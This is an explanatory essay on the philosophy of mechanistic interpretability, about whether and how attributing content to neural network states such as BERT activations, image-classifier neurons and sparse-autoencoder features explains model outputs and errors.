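# Explaining neural network outputs by what their internal states represent

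## Networks, internal states and what they are said to represent

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers design the steps and the training procedure. Training then automatically sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what each step does. So a person with the network's files can inspect every number it computes on the way to an answer and still not know why it gave that answer rather than another.

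Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these inner computations to explain what networks do. Researchers often pick out an internal state and claim that it represents a particular thing, such as a cat's face, a certain bridge, or a word's being a verb. Such a claim is a content attribution, and researchers use content attributions to explain outputs, especially wrong ones.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a small example. Researchers take BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and train it further to sort English sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Their material is the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of 10,657 labelled sentences that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2019) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*. Afterwards BERT gets this one wrong:

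*John danced waltzes across the room.*

The sentence is fine, but BERT's output is "ungrammatical". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb, when it is a noun.

The example is invented, and Harding does not report that any copy of BERT fails on this sentence. She expects the true explanation of even such a simple error to be far more complicated. But the example is small enough to show exactly what the researcher is claiming, and understanding that claim requires knowing what is inside BERT.

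### From input to output

BERT is a transformer, the same kind of network as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. It first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of the same length for every token. These new lists are called activations.

Each layer does two things. Attention comes first and moves information between positions: for each token the network computes a set of weights over the tokens in the sentence, and adds up, in those proportions, numbers that it derives from their activations. This is how anything about "danced" can affect the numbers at "waltzes". A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position alone. It multiplies the list by a grid of weights, usually to get a much longer list, applies a simple function such as setting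 all negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result back down to the original length. Both steps add their result to what is already there. If one leaves out some rescaling, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a whole layer comes to

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where hₖ is the activation after layer k, aₖ is what attention adds and mₖ is what the MLP adds. The activation at any layer is therefore the starting list plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The additions are convenient for them, because they can ask what a single component contributed, and they can also add something of their own and see what happens.

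In the grammaticality task, a small classifier on top of BERT's last layer turns the activation at the first position into two probabilities, one for "grammatical" and one for "ungrammatical". It reads no other position, so whatever the layers compute about "waltzes" affects the output only if attention carries it to the first position, directly or through other words. A chatbot's last step instead gives a probability to every token that might come next.

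Image classifiers also work in layers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one called InceptionV1. Its input is a grid of pixel values, and each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and replaces any negative result with zero. The paper reports that some neurons in an early layer respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves of one orientation. A neuron in a later layer responds to dogs' heads seen from any angle. The weights between such neurons can also be interpretable. Where one curve neuron feeds a more sophisticated one of the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along a curve.

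### Neurons, directions and features

Some neurons seem to represent one thing, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several different things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they could find no visual similarity that would explain it. Someone who had seen only the cat pictures that activate this neuron would label it "cat face", and the label would be wrong whenever the neuron responded to a car.

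This is one reason why researchers moved from neurons to directions. An activation with 1,000 numbers is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a mixture of neurons with fixed weights, some of which can be negative. Researchers measure how strongly an activation points in a direction by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching weight and adding up the products. There was never much reason to expect single neurons to matter in the residual stream, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, no operation there treats the axis of one neuron differently from any other direction.

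The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent many more things than they have dimensions. High-dimensional spaces have room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so a network could give each thing its own direction with only a little interference. If so, a single neuron would take part in many directions and would look polysemantic. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each thing separately, and some of what networks compute does not seem to lie along straight directions.

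Directions have a practical drawback, which is that there are infinitely many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding the interesting ones without knowing in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations out of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), a team at the AI company Anthropic, describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity* how they did this for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They approximate an activation x by

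x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the learned directions, b is a constant, and f₁(x) ≥ 0 is how strongly the first direction is active on this input. Training jointly minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ and a penalty on the total strength. The penalty drives most strengths to exactly zero.

The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the directions were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

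Researchers now mostly use "feature" to mean one of these directions. The autoencoder identifies each feature only by a number, so people have to interpret what it represents. Feature 31164353 in the largest set is strongly active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on photographs of it, although the team trained the autoencoder only on activations from text. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is the researchers' interpretation of what activates the feature.

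### Vehicle and content

Philosophers distinguish between a representation's vehicle, which does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. In a neural network, the vehicle is an internal state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge interpretability researchers to adopt the distinction because "feature", a central term in the field, can refer to either. It sometimes means a neuron or a direction inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as redness or positive sentiment.

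Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. Iwan Williams collected several examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* *Zoom In* describes features as connected by weights and located in early or late layers, which makes them parts of the network, but it also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are things in the photographs. Templeton and colleagues use "features" for meaningful concepts and, a few paragraphs later, for the units of their autoencoder. The confusion persists in later papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space, whereas *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations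 encode. Even people who agree that features are inside the model may mean different things by the word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that do a particular job), and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

This ambiguity hides a step that can go wrong, even though context usually makes the meaning clear. Calling a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" suggests that finding the direction has already settled what it represents. Barez and colleagues partly build the content into the definition by defining a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. That is a sensible standard for a finished result, but it makes it awkward to discuss a direction whose content is unknown or disputed.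 It is safer to use "feature" only for the vehicle. Whether feature 31164353 represents the bridge is then a question to be settled by evidence.

In the "waltzes" case, the vehicle would be some property of BERT's activation at that word, in some layer, and the content would be that the word is a verb. The researcher could be wrong about either. She might have the content right but look in the wrong layer, or she might have found a state that does cause the error but has less to do with verbs than with, say, the ending "-es". Harding adds that one list of numbers, taken alone, carries no information, just as a single flash of light is no message until one knows what other flashes were possible. So for her the vehicle is, strictly, the whole pattern of activations that a part of the network produces across many inputs, and the activation at "waltzes" represents the word as a verb only in relation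 to that pattern.

"Representation" also has more than one meaning. In machine learning, people often apply the word to any activation, so a network's hidden layers represent the input simply because the network computes them from it. Harding uses the word more strictly, for something that helps to explain behaviour. A representation in this sense must support claims of the form "if the system had not represented this property, it would have failed at the task". She means this as a claim about parts of a system, and it does not require BERT to have beliefs or a point of view. "Took it for a verb" is shorthand for a fact about certain activations and what later layers do with them.

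*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows why the loose notion of representation, as carrying information, cannot explain errors. It compares a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image with a person who sees normally. The first person reaches left for a cup on the right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet her internal states depend on the scene just as reliably as the other person's do, and carry just as much information about it. If representing were only carrying information, her visual system would not be misrepresenting anything. The loose notion also does not give a state a single content, since a cell in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in the image carries information equally about the border of an object and about a patch of texture. The loose notion therefore cannot support the explanation of BERT's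 error, which requires a state that can be wrong and one definite thing for it to be wrong about.

### What the explanation predicts

The researcher's remark about "waltzes" makes three claims. The first is that some of BERT's activations differ systematically between nouns and verbs across a wide range of sentences. The second is that the later layers use this difference to produce the output. The third is that in this sentence, the activation at "waltzes" is of the kind that normally goes with verbs. Harding turns these into three criteria for representation: a state carries information, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent. If nothing in BERT distinguished nouns from verbs, BERT would have no representation of part of speech to get wrong, and the error would need some other explanation.

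If this is right, changing the activation at "waltzes" so that the later layers handle the word as a noun, while leaving everything else as it was, must raise the probability BERT gives to "grammatical". Harding would have the researcher check this separately for each part of the network, since it could hold in one layer and fail in another. Everything else has to stay the same because the activation may also hold information about which words belong together in the sentence, and an edit that scrambled this could change the output for reasons unrelated to nouns and verbs.

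The explanation also has consequences for other sentences, though Harding does not pursue them. If BERT made the error because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, the error should disappear when "waltzes" is replaced with "minuets", which is almost never a verb in English. If the error persists, a rival explanation looks better. BERT may have correctly represented "waltzes" as a noun, and made the error because "danced" seldom takes an object. Both explanations fit the original mistake equally well.

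One standard tool for choosing between such rivals is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's activations. Here they would collect activations at thousands of words whose part of speech they know, train the probe on some of them, check it on the rest and then apply it to "waltzes". If the probe classified the word as a verb, that would support the claim that the activation is of the verb kind, but it would not show that BERT's later layers use this information.

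Researchers use interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a state or the information it carries, for instance by erasing whatever distinguishes nouns from verbs in the activation. Patching replaces an activation with one the network computed for a different input, such as a sentence in which a probe correctly classifies "waltzes" as a noun. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as one that points from verbs towards nouns.

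Suppose a researcher did all this and BERT's answer changed to "grammatical". Philosophers would still disagree about whether the word "verb" explains the error or is only a convenient name for arithmetic that already explains it. The researcher would also have to explain how she tested the attribution, and how she knows that the state represents verbs rather than something that usually occurs with them. If she had the content wrong, it would matter how much of her explanation was wrong as a result. She might still have found the state that caused the error, and might even be able to predict the next one.

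## Whether content explains outputs or only describes the mechanism

Anyone who has BERT's weights can work out its answer to "John danced waltzes across the room" by arithmetic alone. She never has to mention nouns or verbs, and she gets the same result whether or not she knows any English. So what does a researcher add by saying that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb? A sceptic could argue that she adds nothing:

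1. The input, the weights and the rules of arithmetic completely determine the output.
2. One can state all of these without saying what any internal state represents.
3. If some facts completely determine an outcome, nothing else helps to explain it.
4. So what an internal state represents does not help to explain the output.

The first two premises are true. (Chatbots usually pick the next word at random, but the weights determine the probabilities.) The third can't be right. The voltages in the computer's chips determine the output as completely as the weights do, so by the same reasoning the weights would explain nothing either. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, imagines someone who finds a computer on a beach and wants to know how it works. She would probably describe its circuits as logic gates that take in and give out 1s and 0s, even though a description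 in volts would leave nothing out.

So the sceptic needs some reason to accept mathematical descriptions of a network while rejecting descriptions in terms of content.

### Egan's deflationary view

The best-known attempt to give such a reason concerns brains. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, claims that calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. She calls these attributions a gloss, an informal characterisation of a causal process that the theory itself describes in other terms.

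One of Egan's examples is reaching for an object. The motor system takes in information from the eyes and the body's sense of its own position, and computes vector subtraction. If the cup is 40 cm to the right and 10 cm ahead, and the hand is 15 cm to the right and 5 cm ahead, then the hand has to move by (40, 10) − (15, 5) = (25, 5). For Egan, a complete explanation specifies this function, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the neural tissue that realises them. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment, including which outside conditions reliably go with which internal states. These facts explain why subtracting those vectors gets the hand to the cup.

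According to Egan, saying that some neurons represent the cup's location connects the mathematics to what the theorist set out to explain, a person's knowledge of where the cup is. It also lets the theorist classify runs of the process as accurate or mistaken. But the neurons have accuracy conditions only relative to this gloss. She now takes much the same view of mathematical contents. Egan (2018) was "straightforwardly realist" about them, but in the recent summary she sees little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors.

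Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, reconstructs the argument behind this view. Slightly simplified, it goes:

1. Content explains a capacity only if it belongs to the scientific theory proper.
2. It belongs there only if scientists distinguish kinds of internal state partly by their content, and only if some natural relation determines what that content is.
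3. In fact scientists distinguish the states by the mathematical functions they compute, and they choose contents partly for practical reasons.
4. So content does not explain the capacity.

Egan supports the claim about practical reasons with the example of a frog that snaps at flies. The frog's internal state correlates with flies, with frog food and with small dark moving things. A theorist interested in the frog's ecological niche may say the state means "fly", one interested in its survival may say "food", and one interested in how the prey-catching mechanism works may say "small dark moving thing".

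Researchers who study a trained network know its arithmetic in full, while neuroscientists have to discover which function a piece of tissue computes. This seems to help Egan's case, but the arithmetic alone doesn't provide an explanation like "vector subtraction", which explains reaching because it is short and covers every reach. A list of millions of weights is not short, and nobody has a comparable formula for judging whether an English sentence is grammatical. If there is a short description of what BERT's middle layers do, it may well need to mention things like parts of speech. Egan's appeal to mathematics is also disputed for brains. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir presses her on cases where it is indeterminate what a system computes, and doubts that her realism about computation survives them.

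The ecological component applies more easily to neural networks, with the training data replacing the normal environment. A deflationist can say that a property of BERT's activations correlates with verbs across ordinary English, that a noun produced it in this sentence, and that the later layers then responded as they usually do. This is most of what the researcher meant by her remark about "waltzes". Egan would deny only that the word "represents" adds anything.

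Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that Egan draws the line between theory and gloss in the wrong place. They argue that neuroscientists rely on content to identify the vehicles and computations, so it is disingenuous to put content outside the theory. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that neuroscientists rely on experimental variables, such as a feature of the stimulus, which help to determine content but are not content. With networks, the objection is stronger against a researcher who finds a direction by training a probe on words labelled as nouns and verbs than against one who uses a sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need such labels.

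### Cells that compute the same function

Heemskerk accepts the conditions in the second premise but disputes the third, using a 2017 study of macaques by Le Chang and Doris Tsao. Chang and Tsao described faces by 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the hairline or the height of the eyes) and 25 for appearance (such as skin texture and hue). They found that face cells in two brain regions behave as if each cell multiplied the 50 numbers by its own weights and added up the results, which is a dot product. Some cells have their large weights mainly on the shape numbers and others mainly on the appearance numbers. Heemskerk argues that since all the cells compute a dot product, the scientists must be telling the two kinds apart by what they represent.

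Heemskerk anticipates the objection that different weights are a mathematical difference. He replies that no mathematical principle picks out those weights. They describe how a cell responds to particular aspects of a face, and without that link they explain very little about how the animal recognises faces.

All the neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 compute the same kind of function, so this cannot distinguish a curve neuron from a dog-head neuron. But their weights are recorded, and a researcher can use them to tell the neurons apart without looking at a photograph. Egan's premise therefore holds up better for networks than for face cells if the aim is only to tell states apart. To explain why a neuron helps the network classify photographs correctly, however, the researcher has to connect the neuron with something in the photographs.

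Egan would assign that connection to the ecological component. Heemskerk finds this too loose, because faces also reliably occur with hands, which play no part in recognising faces. He narrows the candidates by asking what the system can detect and what its later stages can extract. He illustrates this with "grue", a philosopher's invented colour that is green if seen before 2040 and blue if seen after. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second at green and 100 times at blue, but the neurons it feeds treat anything above 50 as 50. The neuron does not represent grue for the animal, because the animal could not use it to detect grue, even though a scientist who recorded its firing and knew the date could.

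This part of the argument works better for networks than for brains. Chang and Tsao showed that they could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, but the idea that the brain reads the cells in the same way is still a hypothesis. A researcher who studies BERT has access to the later layers and can intervene to find out what they use.

Heemskerk is less convincing when he argues that a change in content always changes the system. He imagines that all faces go flat and each gives off its own sound, and that the cells come to respond to the sounds. Either the animal can no longer recognise faces, or it recognises them by a different calculation. But Egan can accept both outcomes, because the ecological component should predict a failure in changed surroundings, and a different calculation is a mathematical difference.

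His defence also covers only content with a precise definition. He counts "shape" as part of the explanation because Chang and Tsao defined it in exact technical terms. He thinks that describing the cells as representing faces is a gloss, because the study never defines "face" in this way. By that standard, the label "Golden Gate Bridge" on a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet also starts out as a gloss. "Verb" comes closer to meeting the standard, because linguists have explicit criteria for verbs and large collections of labelled text.

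### Ramsey's objection and Yetman's conditions

The philosopher William Ramsey is a realist about representation, but in a 2017 passage quoted by Yetman (2025) in *Representation in large language models*, he objects that almost any causal step between a network's input and output now counts as a representation, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook". If he is right about how the word is used, someone who calls an activation a representation has said only that it is one of those steps, which was already known.

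The objection works against the loose usage. It does not touch claims that demand more of a state, and Yetman sets out what more to demand. On his account, an internal state R of a system S represents z if four things hold:

- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: S can exploit this information.
- Behavior: exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z.
- Role: R plays a mechanistic role in that behavior.

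He measures information by

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

where H(R) is the average surprise at finding out R's value and H(R|z) is the surprise that remains for someone who already knows z. Say R takes two values equally often, so that H(R) is 1 bit. If knowing whether a word is a noun or a verb settles R's value completely, I(R, z) is also 1 bit, and if it makes no difference, I(R, z) is 0. The information condition requires only that it be more than 0, which is a very low bar.

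The role condition alone would be close to what Ramsey calls vacuous, but together with the other conditions it excludes most of the causal steps in a network. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets, and a driver exploits that information by navigating with the map, but not by using it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing the driver does with the map is related to the ink. Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary.

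"Robustly" means that the behavior would survive small changes in the circumstances, including changes that never happen. Yetman thinks content helps explain this robustness. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many starting points. An account in terms of neurons and muscles would be different for each route, but if the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers them all. He admits that unifying cases is not enough to explain them, since "what happens, happens" also applies to every case.

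His example from machine learning is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on transcripts of the board game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. They also trained a version on data that left out a quarter of the possible games. Yetman reports that this version still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary data, compared with 99.99% for the original. A table of memorised sequences would have no entries for the missing games, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. If the model tracks the board, the same explanation covers both the games in its training data and the ones left out.

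Unity alone does not favour Yetman over Egan, because vector subtraction also covers many cases. The stronger reason to attribute content seems to be that a useful explanation should let us predict which other inputs will lead to the same result. A researcher can run BERT to find out what it outputs for any sentence she thinks of, but she can't read off from the weights which sentences will go wrong in the way that the "waltzes" sentence did. If the verb explanation is right, she can name some of them in advance, because they will contain nouns that look like verbs. To do this she needs a description that connects the internal state with properties of sentences, and a content attribution gives her one, whether or not we call it a gloss.

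Robust behavior does not prove that a representation underlies it. Yetman describes a driver, Maha, who picks up her children from school by a route she has never taken. Her arrival alone does not show whether she has a map, tried every road, or turns right out of habit whenever she is lost, in a town where this happens to lead to the school.

### Whether misrepresentation explains mistakes

Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation her third criterion because she wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. A state misrepresents when it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. She follows Nicholas Shea in this, whose theory ties a state's content to the tasks that learning or selection has stabilised. Yetman rejects both Harding's third criterion and Shea's claim that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful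 and unsuccessful behavior".

Yetman gives two counterexamples. In one, a driver has a perfect map of Toronto but fails robustly, because she holds it the wrong way round, with the compass rose opposite to her real compass, and makes only half of the right turns that the map calls for. In the other, a driver's map gets everything wrong except the highways, but she does as well as anyone by keeping to them. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, since the result always depends on how the system uses the representation.

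The examples refute the idea that accuracy always goes with success. But Harding says only that misrepresentation is one source of failure, and that it typically, though not always, makes the system perform worse. Both drivers are compatible with that. It is also strange to object that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own, because the same is true of almost every cause. People explain fires by dropped matches, even though a match can't start a fire without oxygen.

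A single mistake by a trained network also differs from the driver's case because BERT's weights are the same for every sentence after training. If BERT gets thousands of sentences right and then gets the "waltzes" sentence wrong, it has not suddenly changed how it uses its activations, as a driver would by turning a map upside down. Something about the activations on this sentence must be different. A natural candidate is that the activation at "waltzes" is of the verb kind, although the trouble could still lie with "danced". Harding's argument is therefore stronger for isolated errors by a network that is usually right.

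Yetman's warning matters more when a model fails systematically. A model that gives wrong answers to a whole class of questions may have accurate internal states that its later layers use incorrectly, and a researcher who looks only for misrepresentation will miss this. Even then, content may help to explain the mistake, just as working out where the confused driver ends up requires knowing both what her map shows and how she reads it.

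Richmond takes a more relaxed view of error. He thinks that scientists use representational language to build causal models of the brain out of relations in the environment. On this account, calling something a misrepresentation marks it as a departure from the causal structure they mainly want to explain. Often they can ignore such cases, much as mineralogists set aside imperfect crystals. Sometimes the departures are revealing, as when people see faces in electrical outlets. This attitude is sensible for a brain that mostly works, but people often study networks because of their mistakes, and in those cases they cannot set the mistakes aside.

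Egan's view has an awkward consequence here, because she holds that internal states can be mistaken only relative to a gloss. BERT's output is wrong however anyone interprets its activations, because the sentence is grammatical and BERT was trained to label such sentences as grammatical. But the labels it learned from did not include parts of speech. Counting the activation at "waltzes" as a mistake too requires some further reason to judge it by whether it represents the word's part of speech correctly.

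### False explanation or unhelpful gloss

Suppose the researcher is wrong about the content, and the state she found occurs with any word that ends in "-es", whether or not it is a verb. Then "tomatoes" will produce the state and "danced" will not.

Harding, Heemskerk and Yetman can all say that the researcher's explanation is false. She was right that this state caused the error and wrong about why "waltzes" produced it. For Egan, the content the researcher assigned is only a poor gloss, but the researcher's belief that the state correlates with verbs in ordinary English is a false claim within the ecological component of the theory. Richmond would call the explanation a bad causal model. He gives the example of hippocampal cells whose activity correlates with both a mouse's location and the direction it is about to turn. Experimenters found that the second correlation arises only because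 mice drift to one side before they turn, and he thinks this is reason enough to say that the cells represent location.

Yetman uses a case from McCoy and colleagues (2019) to show how such an error can be discovered. BERT did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another by using a shortcut, accepting any conclusion made up of words from the premise. By this shortcut, "the lawyer saw the judge" follows from "the judge saw the lawyer". BERT's results on ordinary test sets fit the shortcut and a representation of logical consequence equally well, but when McCoy and colleagues chose sentences for which the shortcut fails, BERT failed too. Anyone who had said that BERT represented logical consequence would have wrongly predicted success on these sentences, even if they meant the attribution only as a gloss.

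Some philosophers would reject both the correct attribution, "BERT relies on shared words", and the wrong one, "BERT recognises logical consequence". Hutto and Myin (2021), in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, argue that if content is only a convenient label, the main motive for positing representations disappears. Harding also leaves room for an error theory, on which all talk of what language models represent is misleading. A defender of that theory would still have to explain why the first attribution predicts BERT's answers so much better than the second.

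In harder cases, no input could separate the candidates. People could play a game by moving coins around a table, with legal sequences of moves that match Othello's exactly. If transcripts of the two games used the same symbols, the same training would produce the same weights. The model's outputs would be the same whether its states represented discs or coins, so Egan could say that the choice depends on what we want to explain. Even Heemskerk tolerates some indeterminacy, provided that the competing descriptions pick out the same phenomena. Someone who insists that only one description is correct would have to find the difference outside the network, perhaps in its history or in what people use it for.

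## What settles which content a state has

The claim that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb is accurate only if something makes "verb" the right content for the state at that word. Otherwise, one could just as well say that the state represents "verb, or noun that looks like a verb", in which case BERT represented the word correctly.

If a horse in poor light sets off the brain state that dogs normally set off, why does the state misrepresent the horse as a dog, rather than correctly represent something broader that includes the horse? The same question arises for every error, because one can always add the error's cause to the content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren (2026) retell it in *The Concept of Representation in ML*.

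A neuron in an image classifier is a simpler example than BERT. Suppose the neuron is active on photographs of cats and some photographs of foxes, and the classifier labels those foxes "cat". If the neuron represents cats, it misrepresents the foxes, and the later layers respond correctly to wrong information. If it represents cats-or-foxes, it is accurate, and the error lies in the later layers, which treat its activity as sufficient for the label "cat". Explaining or correcting the error therefore requires knowing which content the neuron has.

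Listing more photographs that activate the neuron won't settle what it represents, because the list doesn't show which activations are mistakes. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between John and Steve, John points out that a horse detector that sometimes activates for cows in the dark would look like a detector for several things. Nobody would say that the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 misrepresents cars as cats, but a neuron that responds to both cats and foxes might be misrepresenting foxes as cats.

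### Information and the learning period

According to informational theories, a state's content depends on what the state correlates with. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 photographs, including 1,000 of cats and 100 of foxes. A neuron is active on 950 of the cats, on the 20 foxes that face the camera, and on nothing else.

Fred Dretske set a strict standard, which Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) summarise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* A state carries the information that p only if the probability of p is 1, given the state and suitable background conditions. When the neuron is active, the probability of a cat is 950/970, or about 98%, so it does not carry the information that there is a cat, though it does carry the information that there is a cat or a fox.

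Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of its content. This doesn't decide between the two contents, because the neuron raises the probability of a cat from 10% to 98% and the probability of a cat or a fox from 11% to 100%. Choosing the content that the neuron carries most information about doesn't help either. By the measure that Yetman uses, I(R, z), whether the neuron is active carries 0.41 bits about whether there is a cat, 0.40 about whether there is a cat or a fox, and 0.43 about whether there is a cat or a fox facing the camera. The last content scores highest because it counts the neuron's false alarms as correct. A content that also excluded the 50 cats the neuron missed would score higher still, and by that standard no state could ever be wrong.

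To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period, so it can misrepresent things afterwards. This suits trained networks better than animals, since a network's weights stop changing at a definite moment and the training photographs may still be available. If none of them showed foxes, the neuron was active only on cats when training ended, and its later responses to foxes look like errors.

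The probability of a cat or a fox was then also 1, because every cat is a cat or a fox. The neuron would also have responded to a fox facing the camera if there had been one, so Dretske would need a further reason to prefer the narrower content, "cat". If the training set did include foxes and the neuron still responded to a few of them, his strict standard would rule out "cat".

### What training selected the neuron for

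Selected-function theories, also called teleosemantics, offer such a reason. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that has stopped still has that function but fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan and others argue that, in the same way, a state can have the function of representing horses even when a cow triggers it.

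For the classifier, training takes the place of evolution. The training program compares the output for each photograph with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When a photograph was labelled "cat", activity in the neuron raised the score for "cat" and reduced the error, so training strengthened the response. When a photograph was labelled "fox", the same activity increased the error, so training weakened the response. If this is how training went, the neuron exists because it responds to cats, despite also responding to foxes, so it represents cats. If the labels had put cats and foxes in one class, the neuron would exist partly because it responds to foxes.

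A researcher with saved copies of the weights could test this explanation by calculating, at several points in training, whether the adjustment for each photograph raised or lowered the neuron's activity.

She would still have to choose between "cat" and something like "pointed ears above a short muzzle", since nearly every cat that strengthened the neuron had that shape too. Teleosemanticists disagree about such cases. Karen Neander bases content on what a state has the function of responding to, which favours the visible shape. On this approach the neuron might not be wrong about the fox, because the fox does have that shape. Millikan bases content on what has to be true for the users of the state to succeed. Here the users are the later layers, which get the label right only if the animal is a cat, so her approach favours "cat".

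The labels alone also don't settle what a state represents. A classifier trained to tell cats from foxes could use one neuron for both and distinguish them with another neuron that responds to bushy tails. Training would then have strengthened the shared neuron's response to foxes, even though the two animals had different labels.

### What the later layers do with it

Shea combines these ideas. On his account, representations are internal entities that stand in exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes to perform a task that evolution or learning has stabilised. He thinks the account applies to deep neural networks as well as brains. To find the neuron's content, one asks which of its many correlations explains how the classifier succeeds.

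Suppose that activity in the neuron adds 4 points to the score for "cat" and nothing to the score for "fox". Then the classifier succeeds because the neuron's activity correlates with the presence of cats, and its responses to foxes are errors. Now suppose that the activity adds 3 points to both scores, and that the tail neuron's activity determines which score is higher. Then the classifier succeeds because the first neuron's activity correlates with the presence of either animal. If the classifier labels a fox "cat", the error is in the tail neuron, which may have failed to respond because the fox was facing the camera and its tail was hidden. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by activating the first neuron artificially and seeing which scores rise. In the second case, changing that neuron so that it ignores foxes would make the classifier worse.

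One commenter on the dialogue between John and Steve reaches a similar view without appealing to training. If someone sees a cow in the dark and confidently expects a horse when the light goes on, she was wrong. If she expects brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, her state may have meant exactly "horse or cow in the dark". The commenter thinks a history of optimisation is irrelevant, because people can be right or wrong about stars and comets, which did not particularly matter to their evolutionary fitness.

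Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates the disagreement. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a human being, with no evolutionary or personal history. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content until he began to learn from feedback. The equivalent for a classifier would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the trained weights. On Shea's view, if nobody trained it further, it would never represent anything, even though it would give the same output as the trained classifier for every photograph.

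This is awkward for anyone who wants content to explain particular outputs. Shea could reply that content also explains why the classifier is right so often. Its success comes from learning in the trained network but is a fluke in the random file. Ordinary copies of a trained network don't raise the problem, since they inherit their weights from the original.

### Similar structure

Structural theories start from a whole set of states. A dot on a map stands for Oslo partly because of where it lies relative to the other dots. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) reviews evidence that language models have internal arrangements of this kind. For example, red is more like orange than like green, and in some models the arrangement of the states for colour words roughly matches such similarities. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with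 their numerical codes, and it produced good codes for related names that were not among the examples.

But similar structure is too easy to find. Any five states can be matched with any five objects if we can choose which relations count. Even a strict match doesn't settle content, because rotating a map changes none of the distances between its points. Patel and Pavlick found that GPT-3 could also handle small grid worlds they had rotated. Since the distances were the same, the direction of north must have come from the examples in the prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that structure helps to fix content only when combined with causal links and a suitable history.

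The same weakness affects the well-known Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that larger models agree more about which inputs are similar to each other, and took this as a sign that the models are approaching a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that agreement between two models does not show what either of them represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models appear more similar by chance, and that many of the reported effects disappear after controlling for this.

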